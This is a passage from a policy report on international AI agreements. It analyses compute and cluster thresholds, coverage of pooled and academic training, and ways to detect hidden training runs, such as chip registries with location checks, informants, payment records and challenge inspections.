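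The assumption that innocent states refuse 20 percent of inspections matters just as much. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state may fear that whatever it shows to prove its compliance will also help its enemies. An innocent state might refuse, for example, because the chips are next to a military laboratory. Less intrusive inspections would make refusals more informative, because innocent states would have less reason to refuse. If innocent states refused half of all inspections, a refusal would raise the 10 percent only to 15. If inspectors could protect secrets so well that innocent states refused only 5 percent of the time, a refusal would raise it to 64.

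A government can misjudge a host if it treats each of the host's acts as independent evidence. If the host refuses an inspection but closes the project, the two acts nearly cancel out, and the chance that it was tolerating the project ends at about 11 percent. But that figure assumes the acts are independent, and a host that was tolerating the project might close it to make up for the refusal. Likewise, if a host refuses three times because of the same military laboratory, the second and third refusals add little evidence.

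### Acts that are costly to fake

An act is good evidence of a state's innocence if a guilty state would lose much more by it than an innocent one. Both would lose little by passing a law against forbidden training, so the law is almost no evidence of whether a state backs a project.

Prosecution is riskier for a guilty state, because a defendant in open court might name the officials who helped. But a state can charge only minor participants, hold the trial in secret or quietly release people afterwards. It may also prosecute for reasons other than stopping the crime. *Take the bribe but watch your back* (Messieh, 2024) interprets the imprisonment of a Russian security officer who took bribes from cybercriminals as an effort to maintain the Kremlin's protection racket rather than a crackdown. Other governments should look at whom the state charges and whether those people serve their sentences.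 Refusing to extradite them is weaker evidence of toleration, since many countries, including Russia, forbid the extradition of their own citizens.

Records of chip purchases, electricity use, payments and logins are harder to fake, because foreign companies hold matching copies. A forger in country C would need a fake chip invoice that matched the manufacturer's books and a fake payment record that matched a foreign bank's. Genuine records would reveal the state-owned company's discount. Sharing records would also expose personal data and trade secrets, so an innocent state may reasonably ask to share only the records about the project.

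Admitting inspectors is convincing if they arrive quickly and can choose where to look. After a month's delay, they may find an empty warehouse.

None of this separates a state that couldn't act from one that didn't bother to, since neither has any involvement to hide. An offer of help can separate them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that other governments see a 60 percent chance that country B is unable to stop the start-up, a 30 percent chance that B is ignoring it and a 10 percent chance that B backs it. They offer to send experts at their own expense. An unable state would accept 80 percent of the time, an indifferent one 20 percent and one that backs the start-up 10 percent.

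| | Unable | Ignoring | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 60 percent | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| If B accepts | 87 percent | 11 percent | 2 percent |
| If B declines | 27 percent | 53 percent | 20 percent |

The offer is also useful in itself, because if B really is unable, the experts may be able to stop the project.

### Giving up a small project to protect a larger one

A state that secretly runs a large project could close a small one to look cooperative. Recorded Future thinks Russia does something similar, giving up money launderers such as Cryptex while protecting hackers useful to its intelligence services.

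The worked example does not allow for this, because it concerns only whether the state backs the project it closed. Suppose another government wants to know whether the host has a larger secret project, and initially puts the chance at 10 percent. A host with such a project might be especially eager to close the small one to protect it, and do so 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for an honest host. Closure would then raise the other government's estimate slightly, from 10 to 12.5 percent.

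Other governments can make the trick harder by choosing the tests themselves. Recorded Future saw the Cryptex arrests as a departure from Russia's habit of leaving cybercriminals alone. But it did not conclude that Russia had stopped protecting the most useful hackers, because Russia had taken no visible action against several people whom Western police had named. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise keep a list of every project they had asked about, recording its size and how the host responded. They could also ask for the small project's records and trace its suppliers, staff and money, which might lead to the larger one.

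A large AI project is also harder to hide than a hacker with a laptop. Somebody has to buy, house and power the thousand or so H100s needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A state could disguise such a cluster as an ordinary data center, but inspectors would at least know where to look. They would lose that advantage if the state were protecting a more dangerous project that needed less computing power. For example, it could hand over a pool of hobbyists while a dozen of its soldiers fine-tuned a published model on 16 chips.

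## Which developers and activities an agreement should cover

Negotiators have to decide which developers and activities an agreement covers, and a state has to answer only for those. Rules that cover too little may leave a dangerous project legal, but if they cover too much, governments will promise things they can't deliver and most of the burden will fall on harmless researchers. An agreement could define its coverage in five ways.

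| Basis | Whom it catches | Whom it misses | Cost to ordinary research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Anyone whose run passes the limit | People who improve published models cheaply; small specialized models | None below the limit; delay or a ban above it |
| Cluster size | Owners of many chips, whatever they use them for | Owners of few chips | Registration of university clusters, including some that do little AI work |
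| Measured capability | Developers of dangerous models of any size | Anyone who doesn't submit a model for testing | Tests that few universities could carry out themselves |
| Act, such as publishing weights or organizing a pool | Publishers and organizers | Private modifiers; pools without an organizer | Less sharing of models |
| Intermediary, such as a host, cloud provider or exchange | Customers of large companies | People with their own machines; unpaid volunteers | Identity checks and mistaken removals |

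### Training compute

A compute limit applies to companies and volunteer networks alike, but proposals differ widely on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or for ways to verify them. Four specify limits: MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table's last column assumes that chips run at 40 percent of peak speed.

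| Proposal | Ban on runs above | License or monitoring for runs above | License or monitoring for clusters above | Time a cluster of that size needs to reach the lower run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | 18 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100-equivalents | 8 years |
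| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100-equivalents | 9.5 months |

Only MIRI's limits on training runs are low enough to affect today's small developers. Covenant-72B, the largest pooled run, used about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP, so the limits in the other three proposals would not apply to any pooled run until one used about twenty times as much compute.

Most academics would stay below even MIRI's lower limit. Eight A100 GPUs, more than many researchers surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues could use, perform about 6 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. But the Swiss universities behind Apertus trained it with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the threshold for MIRI's ban.

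A limit on training also doesn't restrict people who only run a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Otherwise, an agreement would have to cover every small cluster that could run one.

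### Cluster size

A government can apply a cluster limit without knowing what anyone is training. MIRI's draft would give states 120 days to find and register all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if a connection of more than 25 gigabits per second links their machines, or if they work together on one task. Three servers in the same building with eight H100s each would exceed the limit, apparently even if they belonged to three different labs. The draft's examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer, so a center that mostly models the climate would have to register. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely.

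A much lower limit would affect people who have nothing to do with AI. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so MIRI's limit equals about 48 of these cards, which an animation studio might own.

Small clusters are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data center a tenth of that size uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container. MIRI's limit is about 600 times below the size satellites can reliably detect, so governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and owners who come forward.

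### How MIRI's limits fit together

MIRI's draft needs limits on both clusters and runs, because a small cluster can complete a large run if it has enough time. At 40 percent of peak speed, the owner of 16 H100s can do

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

in a year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about five years, by which time the model would probably be outdated, but 10^22 takes only about 18 days. The more optimistic assumptions of Scher and colleagues reduce the five years to two.

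The cluster limit therefore supports the ban at 10^24 FLOP fairly well but hardly supports the monitoring threshold at 10^22. Scher and colleagues accept that people could pass the lower threshold on undeclared chips. For that to take a year, they would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.8, or between two and three gaming cards. They could instead raise the monitoring threshold to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the most compute an unregistered owner can use in a year. INTELLECT-1, trained with 6 × 10^22 FLOP, would then need no approval, while Covenant-72B, trained with 4.8 × 10^23, still would.

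Both runs fall between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. In that range, the current draft allows developers to use only techniques from an approved list and requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run on site. These rules assume that a run takes place in one building. INTELLECT-1's computers were in up to 14 groups, and Pluralis-8B, which also falls in this range, used 330 computers, most of them consumer machines. Inspectors could not realistically visit them all, so this requirement would amount to a ban on pools. The draft also separately restricts research into decentralized training. Negotiators should either ban pools explicitly or create a form of approval that an organizer can obtain for the whole run.

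The lower threshold could still be useful, because universities and companies that obey the law would report their runs. Scher and colleagues hope to learn from these reports how much algorithms have improved despite the agreement. Since a state could not guarantee that everyone will report, it could promise only to check every report it receives.

### Measured capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. A capability rule can therefore only apply once a model exists. Barnett thinks that is too late for the most dangerous models, because a government may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. But a test before publication is early enough for a government that mainly worries about criminals downloading models.

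The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes such a test as part of a bargain. Leading American companies would get an antitrust exemption so they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks. These companies can afford evaluations, but a university that wanted to publish a model would probably need a public body to test it for free.

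A capability rule could apply to models that compute limits miss, such as a small model trained only on viral genomes. But the developers would have to submit the model for evaluation, and someone who intended to misuse it would not submit it. Evaluators would also have to consider how other people could modify the model. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it to cause a catastrophe, or to help build another model that could. To test for that, evaluators would have to fine-tune the model themselves.

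### Publishing weights and organizing pools

A rule that covered every publication of weights would apply to many people. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, which hosts models. They found a growing role for hobbyists, small collectives and groups that repackage other people's models, for example by storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Repackaging adds little to what a model can do. The rule would especially hinder research in Europe, where universities and nonprofits make a larger share of contributions than in the United States or China.

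The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that regulators should focus on "conduct, not code". It opposes a ban on Chinese open models, partly because it is unclear how the ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a modified version on a European server. It also mentions that nearly half of the founders who responded to a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products. Y Combinator was not a neutral party, since it cited the survey in a letter against restrictions.

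The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American agency, took a similar view in 2024. It recommended that the government evaluate and monitor the risks of published model weights but did not call for restricting publication (Venzke 2024, *NTIA's Balanced Approach*). However, it was judging the models of 2024, which were much weaker than Kimi K3.

An agreement could cover only the first publication of a model above some compute or capability limit, and exempt copies and slightly modified versions. It would then apply mostly to companies, which governments can regulate before a model is uploaded. A developer could still publish the training data and code without the weights, but anyone who wanted the model would have to pay to train it.

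Few academics organize pooled runs, so requiring organizers to register them would burden ordinary research little. The requirement would apply to Prime Intellect, Nous, Pluralis and the organizers of Bittensor's subnet, and would give governments a person to contact about each run. It would need an exception for hospitals that train small models together without exchanging patient records, because they use federated learning, which resembles DiLoCo. Exempting runs below 10^22 FLOP would probably exclude them.

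### Hosts, clouds and payments

Many hard-to-find developers depend on the same few companies. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, about 40 percent of new modified models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. A rule about one family of models, applied by one website, could therefore affect much of what small developers publish, though people could evade it by mislabeling their uploads or using another site.

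Cloud providers can check customers who rent many chips, but a developer could avoid the check by dividing a training run among several providers. Ansari compares this to structuring, in which criminals split a large sum of money into amounts too small for banks to report. To detect a divided run, providers would have to share information about their customers, including honest ones.

Payment companies matter mainly for networks that pay their members. If exchanges stopped trading Bittensor's token, TAO, because of one forbidden training run, they would also hurt Bittensor's other subnets.

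Companies that fear a penalty may remove more than the law requires. GitHub took down Tornado Cash's code in 2022, and the Treasury later confirmed that Americans could publish it. Researchers would need a quick way to appeal if a host deleted their model by mistake.

The most workable agreement would limit training by compute and cluster size, require powerful models to be tested before they are first published, and require the organizers of large computing pools to register. Hosts and cloud providers would help enforce these rules. Most private modification of models would remain uncovered, so negotiators would have to decide how much of it to tolerate.

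### When a modification counts as a new model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the developer cannot find out or estimate that amount, the cutoff is a third of a legal compute threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other models.

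Hobbyists are unlikely to get that far. Four RTX 3090s running nonstop at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP a year. At that rate, it would take about nine years to add a third to the training compute of even the smallest model that the guidelines normally treat as general-purpose, and about 300 years for DeepSeek-V3.

But the guideline also doesn't cover some large improvements. DeepSeek turned V3 into the much stronger R1 with only about a fifth more compute. If another company had done this, the extra training would not have made it a provider. Three companies could improve the same model one after another, each adding a quarter of the original compute, and none would reach the one-third threshold. A modifier may also add more compute below the threshold when the original model is larger. For Kimi K2.5, a third is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the compute used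 to train Covenant-72B.

MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training is the same whatever the size of the original model. It would have prohibited the additional training for R1 but would hardly affect hobbyists. A fixed limit suits an agreement about dangerous models better than one proportional to the original model's size, because the danger doesn't depend on each developer's share of the work. Neither kind of limit would stop someone from removing a model's safeguards, which takes far less compute.

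### How nuclear inspectors treat small amounts

The IAEA has a similar problem with nuclear material. It defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or an amount of highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Its inspectors try to detect within about a month if a state diverts that much unirradiated material. States must also account for smaller amounts, but under its standard agreement the agency can exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total if a state asks.

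An AI agreement could likewise define how much unmonitored computing power is significant, and openly tolerate smaller amounts. The definition would have to include time, because a chip can do more training every day, whereas a kilogram of plutonium remains a kilogram. Negotiators might, for example, set it at the number of chips that could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is about 80 H100s. MIRI's cluster limit is a fifth of that, so five owners just below the limit would together have about a significant quantity.

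Plutonium is also a more stable thing to regulate than compute, because the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks every year. Critics have long argued that skilled designers could make a bomb with much less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, but the amount needed doesn't keep falling.

Scher and colleagues mention another such treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. It ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, although all three countries continued to test underground for decades.

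### Falling limits and the dispute over research

To keep the same models out of reach, an agreement must lower its limits as algorithms improve. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

Barnett cites estimates that the necessary compute falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or in less than 14 months at the fastest. The cluster limit would have to fall as well, and at the fastest rate it would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one gaming card within a year.

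MIRI wants to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) explains why limits on chips would not be enough. He cataloged 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimated how much computation the original experiments used. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s. A quarter took a negligible amount of computation. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could now do in less than two hours.

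Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the research took more compute than they show. But researchers under a compute limit would have had a reason to use less.

The same findings suggest that a research ban would be hard to enforce. Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft, concedes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that clusters of about eight H100s are effectively undetectable. But he expects researchers to need more chips to find out which ideas are worth keeping, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. He also estimates, in a figure he calls speculative, that a ban would reduce the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law.

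If progress slowed in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10 percent would mean that the compute needed for a given capability fell by about 10 percent a year instead of two-thirds. The limit would then take 42 years to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22. But progress may not be proportional to effort, since a few people could make an important discovery. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research. Such systems are easy to copy and would be much harder for governments to detect than human researchers.

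The ban's scope is also difficult to define. Scher and colleagues would exempt work on specific applications, but a method that halves the cost of training a medical model may work just as well for a chatbot. A division of the technical body would decide such cases. Every member state would have a representative there, but at first only the United States and China could veto the body's decisions. Other countries' scientists could therefore lose a field of research without their governments having much say.

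How much a ban would slow progress is an open question, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future research.

Whether an agreement needs the ban depends on how long the agreement is supposed to last. States could adopt compute and cluster limits for a year or two and then renegotiate them, accepting that developers might be able to build some dangerous models sooner than expected. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and limits on chips alone would almost certainly fail over that long a period.

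### Options for academics

Academic researchers would bear much of the burden of these rules, although few of them could train a dangerous model. An agreement could exempt them, have them register, or offer them supervised computers.

An exemption is the simplest option, but it would be hard to limit. If it covered all academic work, two universities could train a model such as Apertus while a company could not train an equally capable one. Scher names rogue academics and other researchers with few resources among the three groups that might break a research ban, though he expects them to make slow progress, if any. An exemption that applied only below 10^22 FLOP would be safer but would change nothing, because MIRI's draft already requires no approval below that amount.

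To register, a university might list its clusters once a year, name a person responsible for each, and file a short plan before any run above 10^22 FLOP. This would take much less of a researcher's time than the visit by two countries' inspectors that MIRI's draft requires. Scher's catalog of 28 ways to verify a research ban includes registering research plans in advance. Inspectors who became suspicious could compare a plan with the cluster's records, though the plan alone would not prove what the lab later did.

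The third option is for the state to provide the computers and supervise their use, as Switzerland could with Alps and France with Jean Zay. The operator can see who is using the machine and stop a job. Barnett describes how regulators could allocate central cloud computing in fixed budgets, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, which is about what one H100 can do in that time. Many of the academics in the 2024 survey would welcome this, since few of them had access to H100s. But a lab that uses eight A100s all month already does more than two and a half times that budget, so it would need a larger one before it gave up its own machine.

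Public computers would also give officials influence over research. A scientist who studies how the police use AI, for example, may not want to depend on the government for computing time. So supervised machines should be optional for most labs, and those that prefer their own should only have to register.

Supervised machines would be most useful for academic runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, because inspectors could check many projects at one site. They would not help the Swiss universities train a successor to Apertus, because that run would probably exceed 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft lets the technical body permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The body would probably refuse a run for a general-purpose language model, even one from a public university.

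## How compliance could be checked among small and scattered developers

Inspectors looking for a large company's training run can start by looking for the data center. *Transformer* describes multi-gigawatt data centers as half the size of Manhattan and easy to track. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) adds that, until recently, developers of the most advanced models had to put their chips at a single site.

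A scattered training run isn't housed in a single building, and its electricity use is hard to notice. Ansari reports that training BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as 16 American homes. A gaming computer uses no more power training a model overnight than running a demanding game. Ansari also found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training.

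Governments could still get other evidence from records of who has the chips, people who know about a training run, payments, whatever open projects publish, and visits to suspicious sites.

### Rahman's study of scattered clusters

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether developers could get around MIRI's draft agreement by spreading their chips over many places. Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator that reproduces the results of published experiments and used it to predict how larger runs would perform. He concludes that small unregistered clusters could jointly exceed the proposed limits, at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

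It is more certain that developers could evade low limits than high ones. Covenant-72B was trained over the internet with almost half of 10^24 FLOP, so a run about twice as large would pass that limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times as large as Covenant-72B's. Rahman's simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 participants. He extrapolates from them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of participants. He also converts losses in model quality into lost compute, using a formula that other researchers fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the formula is wrong for larger runs, evasion could be harder or easier than he calculates.

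Rahman then rates six countermeasures. The ratings are his judgments and not results of the simulation.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Does Rahman recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
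| Rewards and protection for informants | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

The private group in this analysis is a single organization that buys the chips for every site and hires technicians to install them, whereas members of a volunteer pool supply their own computers and maintain them at home. The two "high" ratings for measures that Rahman recommends are therefore probably too optimistic for volunteers.

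Rahman rates traffic monitoring low because encryption hides the content of most internet traffic, leaving only its volume and destination visible. Kryś and colleagues think the amount of data and the addresses involved might reveal a training run split among cloud providers, if the providers share what they see.

### Chip records and cluster registration

A chip registry begins with a count of existing AI chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post by Rahman, expects governments to locate a very large share of them when the agreement starts. Owners would then report every chip they bought, sold or scrapped, and officials would check the reports against manufacturers' sales records. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because many data centers don't train AI and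 only a few companies make the chips.

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. They can pick some at random from the registry and check that each is where its owner says it is. If a share f of the chips is missing and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip. Such checks would work well against a state that diverted chips on a large scale, but much less well against a small group. Ignoring the losses from spreading them out, 1,600 H100s could do 10^25 FLOP in six months, and they are only about 0.01 percent of the roughly 15.7 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI counted worldwide. If that share were missing, 300 checks would have a 3 percent chance of finding a missing chip, and inspectors would need about 30,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

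Doing that many checks would be practical if chips could report their own locations. A server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Several servers in different places narrow the location further. Delaying the answer can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

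MIRI's *Summary* warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to answer location checks from somewhere else. Most chips already in use can't do such checks, and Rahman expects this gap to last as long as those chips do. A registry also shows only where a chip is, not whether its owner is using it to train a forbidden model or predict the weather.

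Registering a cluster also gives inspectors the owner's account of what the chips are for, which they can compare with electricity bills and the machines' logs. This works for universities and companies that want to obey the law. Customers of cloud providers are easier to check because, as Ansari notes, providers already record the type of chips and the hours each customer uses. Under one proposal he describes, providers would add up these hours and raise a warning when a customer approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. But these records don't cover chips that people own themselves.

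Rahman adds a second test for registration to MIRI's draft, based on memory. A cluster would have to be registered if it had more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. That is the amount of memory in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A site trains most efficiently when its chips can hold the whole model, and some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. A limit on computing power alone therefore lets some unregistered sites work with much larger models than others.

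Rahman estimates that the memory limit would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. His April post says the limit nearly doubles the cost, but the full paper, published in May, puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for a model of 10^25 FLOP. Either way, evasion becomes more expensive but remains possible, and inspectors have more sites to find.

The paper calls the burden on everybody else minimal, since ordinary research workstations stay below the limit. That is mostly true, but some single machines would exceed it. A server with eight AMD MI300X chips has 1,536 gigabytes of this memory, although it is only about as fast as 11 H100s. A lab with one would have to register because of the new rule. Home computers would not be affected, so the rule would not cover a pool like the one that trained Pluralis-8B.

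### Informants

Inspectors can also rely on people who take part in a forbidden run, or notice one, to report it. If n people know about a run and each has an independent chance q of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report follows the same formula as the chance of at least one violation:

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is only about 10 percent in a group of ten, but 63 percent among 100 people and nearly 100 percent among 1,000. Rahman relies on this effect when he argues that scattered training runs are vulnerable to informants, because every additional site needs people to buy, install and maintain equipment.

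The 1 percent figure is an assumption, and the little available evidence suggests lower rates. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used almost the same formula to estimate how long large groups can keep secrets. He took three secrets that insiders exposed after 6 to 25 years: the American surveillance program PRISM, the Tuskegee study (in which doctors left men with syphilis untreated), and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates of q range from 0.0004 to 0.0245 percent a year.

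| People who know | q = 1 percent | q = 0.0245 percent | q = 0.0004 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | 2 percent | 0.04 percent |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100 percent | 22 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100 percent | 91 percent | 4 percent |

Grimes meant these rates as lower bounds. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about it, so the rate among those who did know must have been higher. But he used only secrets that came out, which makes people seem more likely to talk than they are. At his highest rate, 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for about three years, and at his lowest for about 170 years, so the rate is too uncertain for an agreement to depend on.

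The formula also assumes that people decide independently. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, makes the same assumption and treats the chance of a leak as unaffected by what happened before. But members of a group choose each other, share opinions and watch how the group treats those who leave. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a group is so loyal that nobody will ever report it, and a 50 percent chance that each member reports it with a probability of 2 percent a year. The average probability per member is still 1 percent a year. However, the chance of a report within a year is 43 percent for 100 people, and it can't rise above 50 percent however large the group is.

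Committed volunteers are the clearest example of why it may be hard to rely on informants. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least 87 percent of the informants studied had moral reasons for coming forward. But someone who joins a volunteer pool because they believe AI should belong to everyone may have moral reasons to keep quiet. Volunteers may also know each other only by screen names, so even a willing informant might have little to tell.

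If anyone can join a network, a government doesn't need an informant, because a government official can contribute a computer and watch the training run from the inside. The chance that a member will inform matters most for groups that choose their members, and these groups are usually smaller.

Governments could try to encourage tips by paying for them. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips. Rahman reports that the Senate has passed a bill to do the same for tips about smuggled AI chips, and he would extend the idea to forbidden training runs. Beri and Baker also support rewards, which were rarely available in the cases they studied but played a part in 27 percent of them. But a share of the penalty is worth little if the offender is a volunteer group with no money, so an agreement would need a fund that pays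 fixed amounts for tips about such groups.

Informants also need protection. Between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample faced retaliation, and four received death threats. In a group of ten, the others may guess who talked as soon as inspectors arrive. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) studies how to let reports influence the choice of inspection targets without making any single report obvious. Regular random inspections would help, because a visit would no longer prove that somebody had talked.

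*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests something similar for companies in countries that might silence informants. Employers would regularly send all their relevant staff to a building that foreign inspectors control, where each employee could speak privately. Because everyone would go, a visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something. A volunteer network, however, has no employer to send its members.

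### Payments and purchases

Investigators can look for organizations that buy more chips, servers or electricity than their declared work requires. Rahman thinks a private group in a market economy would struggle to hide the purchases for a large scattered run, which would cost millions to billions of dollars. He compares splitting up these purchases to structuring, which banks already know how to look for. A state can hide such spending more easily, for instance in a military budget. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats financial audits as only a supplement, because people can forge documents, but notes that forgery is riskier if an accountant might report it.

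The method fails for pools whose members already own their computers, because those members don't have to buy anything. It works better if the network pays them. Bittensor's payments, for example, are on a public ledger, so an investigator can see which accounts earn money from a training run, and when. One person can have several accounts, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people. The investigator still needs an exchange's customer records to learn names.

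### What open projects publish

Many decentralized projects make an inspector's work easy because they want attention. They recruit contributors in public and say what hardware they need. Prime Intellect showed the progress of INTELLECT-1 on a public dashboard during the training run. Projects also publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training.

An inspector can use this information to predict when a run will pass a limit. Covenant-72B trained on about 200 million tokens in each 21-minute round, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP a day by the formula 6ND. Somebody who saw these figures in the first week could have calculated that the run would pass 10^24 FLOP after about five and a half months, if it continued that long.

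Inspectors can test whether a project has published false figures. They could take two successive checkpoints and the data used between them, repeat that part of the training and see whether they get roughly the same result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes this for large companies, where it requires elaborate precautions to keep the weights and data secret. A project that already publishes both doesn't need those precautions, so the check takes only some computing time.

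Public information does not help detect people who tell nobody what they are doing, such as a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home. It may also come too late if the first public trace of a project is a finished model. A complete ban on computing pools would lead organizers to hide their projects. An agreement that allowed pools below some limit could require organizers to keep a public log and publish checkpoints in return. Most current projects already do much of this.

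### Challenge inspections

If records, tips or logs lead one government to suspect a site in another country, it can name the site for a challenge inspection, and inspectors go there at short notice. MIRI's proposal would let the United States and China demand these inspections and also carry out random ones. Inspectors can count the chips, examine the logs and talk to the staff. What they find at one site may also lead them to the rest of a network. But pools can keep running after losing some of their members, so Rahman recommends coordinated visits to suspected sites rather than visiting them one at a time.

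Rahman cites American and Russian visits to each other's nuclear sites as a precedent, and says there were 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. But the New START treaty allowed each side at most 18 a year, and the visits stopped in March 2020. Inspectors went to bases that the two countries had declared, so the visits resemble checks of registered clusters more than searches for hidden ones.

A closer comparison is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which since 1997 has allowed any member to demand an inspection of any site in another member country. No member did so in the first 25 years. One likely reason is that the accuser reveals what its spies know and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Negotiators of an AI agreement could reduce both risks by giving each party a fixed number of visits a year and expecting it to use them all.

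Challenge inspections are least useful against scattered volunteers. Inspectors need an address, and a pool of volunteers may have hundreds in a dozen countries, some of which may not belong to the agreement. Many would be private homes. In the United States, officials normally need a warrant to search a home, and a foreign government's suspicion might not be enough to get one.

### How much activity inspectors have to find

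The two most detailed reports on verification make different assumptions about how small a violation can be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, even if one organization has spread them over many places. Two thousand H100s running for three months at 40 percent of peak speed do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13 times as much as training Covenant-72B took. The report's methods therefore don't have to detect any pooled training run to date. The report also suggests that a limit of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, and presents the exemption of small users partly as a protection against government overreach.

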